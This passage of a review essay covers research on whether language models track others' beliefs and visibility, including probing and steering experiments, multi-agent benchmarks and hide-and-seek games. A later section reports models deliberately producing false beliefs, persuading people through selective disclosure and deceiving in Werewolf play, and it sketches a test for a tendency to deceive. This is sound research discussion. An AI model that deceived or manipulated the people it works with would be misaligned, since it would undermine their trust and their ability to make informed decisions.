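A "visibility lookback" does the same for sight. The researchers took stories in which Bob couldn't observe Carla, copied in the model's internal activity from versions in which he could, and checked whether its answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink.

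| Where they replaced the activity | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both places at once | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activity in only one of the two places had no effect. We would expect this if each place held a copy of the same label, because changing one copy would leave the two mismatched. Once they match, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds it to what Bob knows.

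A linear probe at layer 27 might read Bob's view of Carla from either place, but it could not have shown that the model needs both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found an even clearer difference between what a probe can read and what controls the answer. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the colour words could tell with 100 per cent accuracy whether a colour came from the belief or from reality. But the part of the activity there that controlled the answer did not separate the two. A swap learned from questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about her belief.

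The model separates the two later, at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues removed a small component of the activity at that point in one model, OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect, so the model normally uses the original component to answer these questions.

Another test examined the link from sight to belief without altering the model's internal activity. It used stories in which two characters paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99 per cent of 200 cases. When the text stated the belief directly, adding a clause about who saw what made little or no difference. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the task or gave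 answers that depended on the order of the sentences, while three with about 7 billion succeeded.

These experiments show that the models track visibility and that this tracking affects their answers, two points that remained open for Labash and colleagues' agent. But the text states outright that Bob can observe Carla, whereas a subordinate must use positions, headings and walls to work out what its opponent can see. Michelson and colleagues found the module for judging the opponent's view the hardest to train. Prakash and colleagues also used only cases that the model answered correctly, 80 in each experiment, so their results explain its successes but don't measure how often it succeeds. With only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what information the visibility lookback retrieves.

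It is also unclear how much of what models use to track beliefs is specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) attributes success on such a task to domain-general mechanisms that detect when a representation diverges from reality. An old photograph of a room can differ from the room today, just as an outdated belief can, and noticing the difference doesn't require thinking about minds. Steele and colleagues similarly report, from a companion study, that models use the same arrangement for fictional, counterfactual and past situations as for beliefs. A general mechanism can still track beliefs correctly, but it would be poor evidence that the model treats other agents as a special kind of thing.

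### When the wording changes

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, examined how stable belief representations are in 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one probe to detect whether it was true and another to detect whether Noor would believe it.

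Probes identified what was true with 95 per cent accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. They were less accurate on Noor's perspective, where the best probes reached about 80 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and about 60 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Further training to follow instructions and hold conversations improved accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models.

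A probe on a large network has thousands of weights and might pick up accidental patterns, so the researchers added two controls. In the first, they shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling breaks every connection between a story and its label, so no probe could beat chance on new stories, however prone it was to accidental patterns. In the second, more informative control, the researchers compressed the activity to 1,000 numbers or fewer before training the probe, and it generally kept most of its accuracy. Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe relied on a visibility cue, since every story states whether the protagonist saw the change.

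Adding either ten random tokens before the statement or an irrelevant statement from another story then reduced accuracy, although these small changes didn't alter Noor's belief. The probes for what was true were much less affected, and were still around 95 per cent accurate with the irrelevant statement.

Bortoletto and colleagues also averaged the difference in a model's activity between right and wrong answers to belief questions, then added this average difference to its activity while it was answering. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 then got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right in 91 per cent of stories, up from 47 per cent. On a task that required inferring a belief from somebody's actions, which the researchers had not used to calculate the difference, its score rose from 31 to 87 per cent. Some other models barely improved. All the tasks came from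 the same collection of stories, so the added activity may partly encode what right answers in that collection have in common.

### Winning without reading the opponent

A model answering a story question has to state a character's belief, whereas the subordinate in a food contest has to act on what it believes about its rival. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured these two abilities separately in a game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker earns a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. The model plays against programs. The more sophisticated ones keep an explicit estimate b of how likely the model is to choose 1, and use it to calculate the probability q that they will choose 1 themselves. Because the researchers can read both numbers, they can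 score the model's forecast of q, its report of b and its points in the game separately.

A seeker can win with inaccurate forecasts. If q is 0.55, a seeker that forecasts 0.95 is badly wrong but still makes the right choice. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged −13.5 points per match as seeker against one of the sophisticated opponents, and +2.3 after training on recorded examples of good moves. A related version, which had also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next move, won more too, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5.

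GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, had similar trouble. Its mean squared error in reporting b was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant guess. When the researchers gave it the correct value of b at 54 decision points, the error in its forecasts of q fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and the rate at which it chose the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent. Correct beliefs also led to better choices than shuffled ones, so the benefit came from their content. GPT-5.4 could clearly use a belief that it had failed to infer, although Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule for turning b into a choice could have been enough to improve its choices.

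In this game, beliefs about what the other player will do next are based on a list of past choices. Nothing is out of either player's sight, so the results are evidence about whether models infer and use beliefs in general, but only indirect evidence about perspective taking.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the food contest in this respect, because its agents actually see different things. The benchmark contains 300 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional house, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent cannot enter some rooms, knows some private facts and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in while only another can reach it. Half the tasks are fully cooperative, and the rest add private goals.

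Before accepting a task, the designers checked that agents could complete it when every agent knew everything. Failures in the real test should therefore come mostly from knowledge being split among the agents rather than from trouble moving around or handling objects. At the end of each run, every agent also answers questions about what another agent knows.

In the headline result, none of the seven models completed any task in the hard set in all three attempts, although they passed the belief questions 45.0 per cent of the time on average. The first figure requires three successes, while the second averages single runs. The table uses the same standard for both abilities and averages the seven models' published scores. Those scores imply 40 tasks in each set.

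| Average over seven models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, single run | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Passed the belief questions, single run | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Completed the task in all three runs | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Passed the belief questions in all three runs | 6.1% | 16.4% |

On the hard tasks, a large gap remains under either criterion. On the standard tasks there is almost no gap, and the two best models, both versions of Google's Gemini, completed tasks more often than they passed the belief questions. How the designers built the hard set probably explains part of this difference. They had a program write new tasks from examples, and for the hard set more of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out, whether or not their belief questions are hard. Three of the models had missing runs, which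 count as failures, but leaving them out gives the same pattern.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 individual failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent that knew the right cabinet told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner couldn't enter.

GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies, and the results seem to conflict. In hide-and-seek it could use an opponent's belief but not infer it, while in the house it could often report what a partner knew but still failed to finish the task. The difference may be how much reasoning it takes to get from the belief to the action. In hide-and-seek, the right choice follows from the opponent's belief in a step or two, whereas in the house an agent has to decide whom to tell, in what order and with how many messages. The food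 contest is more like hide-and-seek, since a player that knows where its opponent will go has almost nothing left to work out.

### Exploiting ignorance and creating it

A subordinate chimpanzee that takes fruit its dominant rival never saw is exploiting the rival's ignorance. Hiding the fruit would create ignorance, and leading the rival to expect fruit somewhere else would create a false belief. These food contests only let the subordinate exploit ignorance, because an experimenter or a program decides what the dominant sees, and by the time the subordinate can act, it can't mislead the dominant. Success in these contests is therefore not evidence of deception or a tendency to deceive.

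The ability to predict a mistake is still useful to a deceiver, and other tests examine whether models can cause one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally–Anne test by giving the model a goal, such as making one character believe that an object is still in a room after it has been moved out. The model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms so that they witness some events and miss others. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34 per cent. People scored between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models, like people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

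In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them, so it showed no sign of the gap between reporting and acting that appears in EnactToM's hard tasks. But the characters in the study go wherever the model sends them and never act on their own. The model is also told to produce the false belief, so the results show what models can do when instructed. Slater and colleagues say explicitly that the results are not evidence about when a model would pursue such a goal unprompted.

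Selective disclosure lies between exploiting ignorance and creating a false belief. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A. The target at first prefers C, would prefer B if it knew everything, and prefers A only if it learns two particular facts. The persuader can therefore win by telling only part of the truth. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant information, OpenAI's o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance if it had to find out by asking. When the targets were humans, who also respond to rhetoric, o3 persuaded them better than people did. A model can thus change people's beliefs without first working out what those beliefs are, so successful manipulation isn't proof of perspective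 taking either.

The rules of some games allow or require players to conceal things or mislead each other, so how often a model does so in them doesn't measure its tendency to deceive. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game in which a player secretly chooses which of its pieces is royal and can change that choice during play without the opponent seeing. The paper also describes WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf. Models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of their turns, but that role requires them to mislead the other players.

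To test deception in a food contest, the designers would have to give the subordinate player an action that changes what its opponent sees. Suppose that in Standoff the large treat is worth 6 points and the small one 1. The opponent has seen where the large treat is, and the treat is about to move to another box. Before it moves, the player can give up 2 points to lower a screen in front of the opponent. If the opponent doesn't see the move, it goes to the old box and the player gets the large treat.

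| Situation | Points without the screen | Points with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent would otherwise see the move | 1 | 4 |
| A wall already blocks the opponent's view | 6 | 4 |
| The opponent can see through the screen | 1 | −1 |
| The large treat stays where it is | 1 | −1 |

An agent could learn from reward alone to lower the screen in the first situation. The other three rows are controls, where lowering the screen loses points because it doesn't change where the opponent will go. To show that the agent lowers the screen to change what the opponent sees, the researchers would have to test it in situations left out of training or with new ways of blocking the view. To measure a tendency to deceive, they would also have to give the agent an honest way to do reasonably well and not instruct it to mislead.

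The grid contest in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* already has an opponent that responds to the learner. It heads for what it believes is the nearest food and gives up if it believes the learner is closer. A learner could therefore drive it away from food by approaching first. This would be intimidation, not deception, because the opponent would give up based on a true belief about where the learner is.

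### What reading about minds changes

The gridworld agents started from random weights and learned from rewards or labelled choices. Their training included no descriptions of seeing or knowing. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, in which people often explain what others saw, missed and wrongly assumed. When a Standoff network trained only with informed opponents fails against mistaken ones, we can't conclude that a language model will fail too. Likewise, finding the visibility lookback in a language model doesn't show that training on rewards in a food contest would produce a similar mechanism.

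*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) points out that the standard tests are probably in language models' training text, so a model that succeeds may be matching a familiar pattern. Neither the chimpanzee tests nor the gridworld contests have this problem. To avoid it, the paper uses a new team game in which a model has to act on what others know and on whether it lacks information itself.

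Failures are also ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses altered versions of the classic tasks, such as one in which the misleadingly labelled bag is transparent. Models that pass the original often fail these versions. But a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, and spelling out what transparency implies removes many of the errors. Such a model may understand that seeing leads to knowing but not realise that the character can see into the bag. The transparent barrier in the 2000 chimpanzee tests raised a similar doubt.

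*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out more generally that a test designed for people supports a conclusion about theory of mind only if we make assumptions about how people solve it. Those assumptions need separate support for language models, and experiments that change a model's internal activity are valuable partly because they can help provide it.

Training by reward can also bring back the gridworld agents' problems. Xie and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement on recorded rounds of hide-and-seek. As seeker, the trained model averaged 38 points per match against a program that repeats or switches its choice depending on the last result. It averaged 1 point against an opponent that models its rival's learning, and it lost to GPT-5.4 by 9. Without scores from before the training, it is unclear how much of this pattern the training caused. But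 a model trained on a lot of text about minds can still end up with a strategy that works mainly against one predictable opponent.
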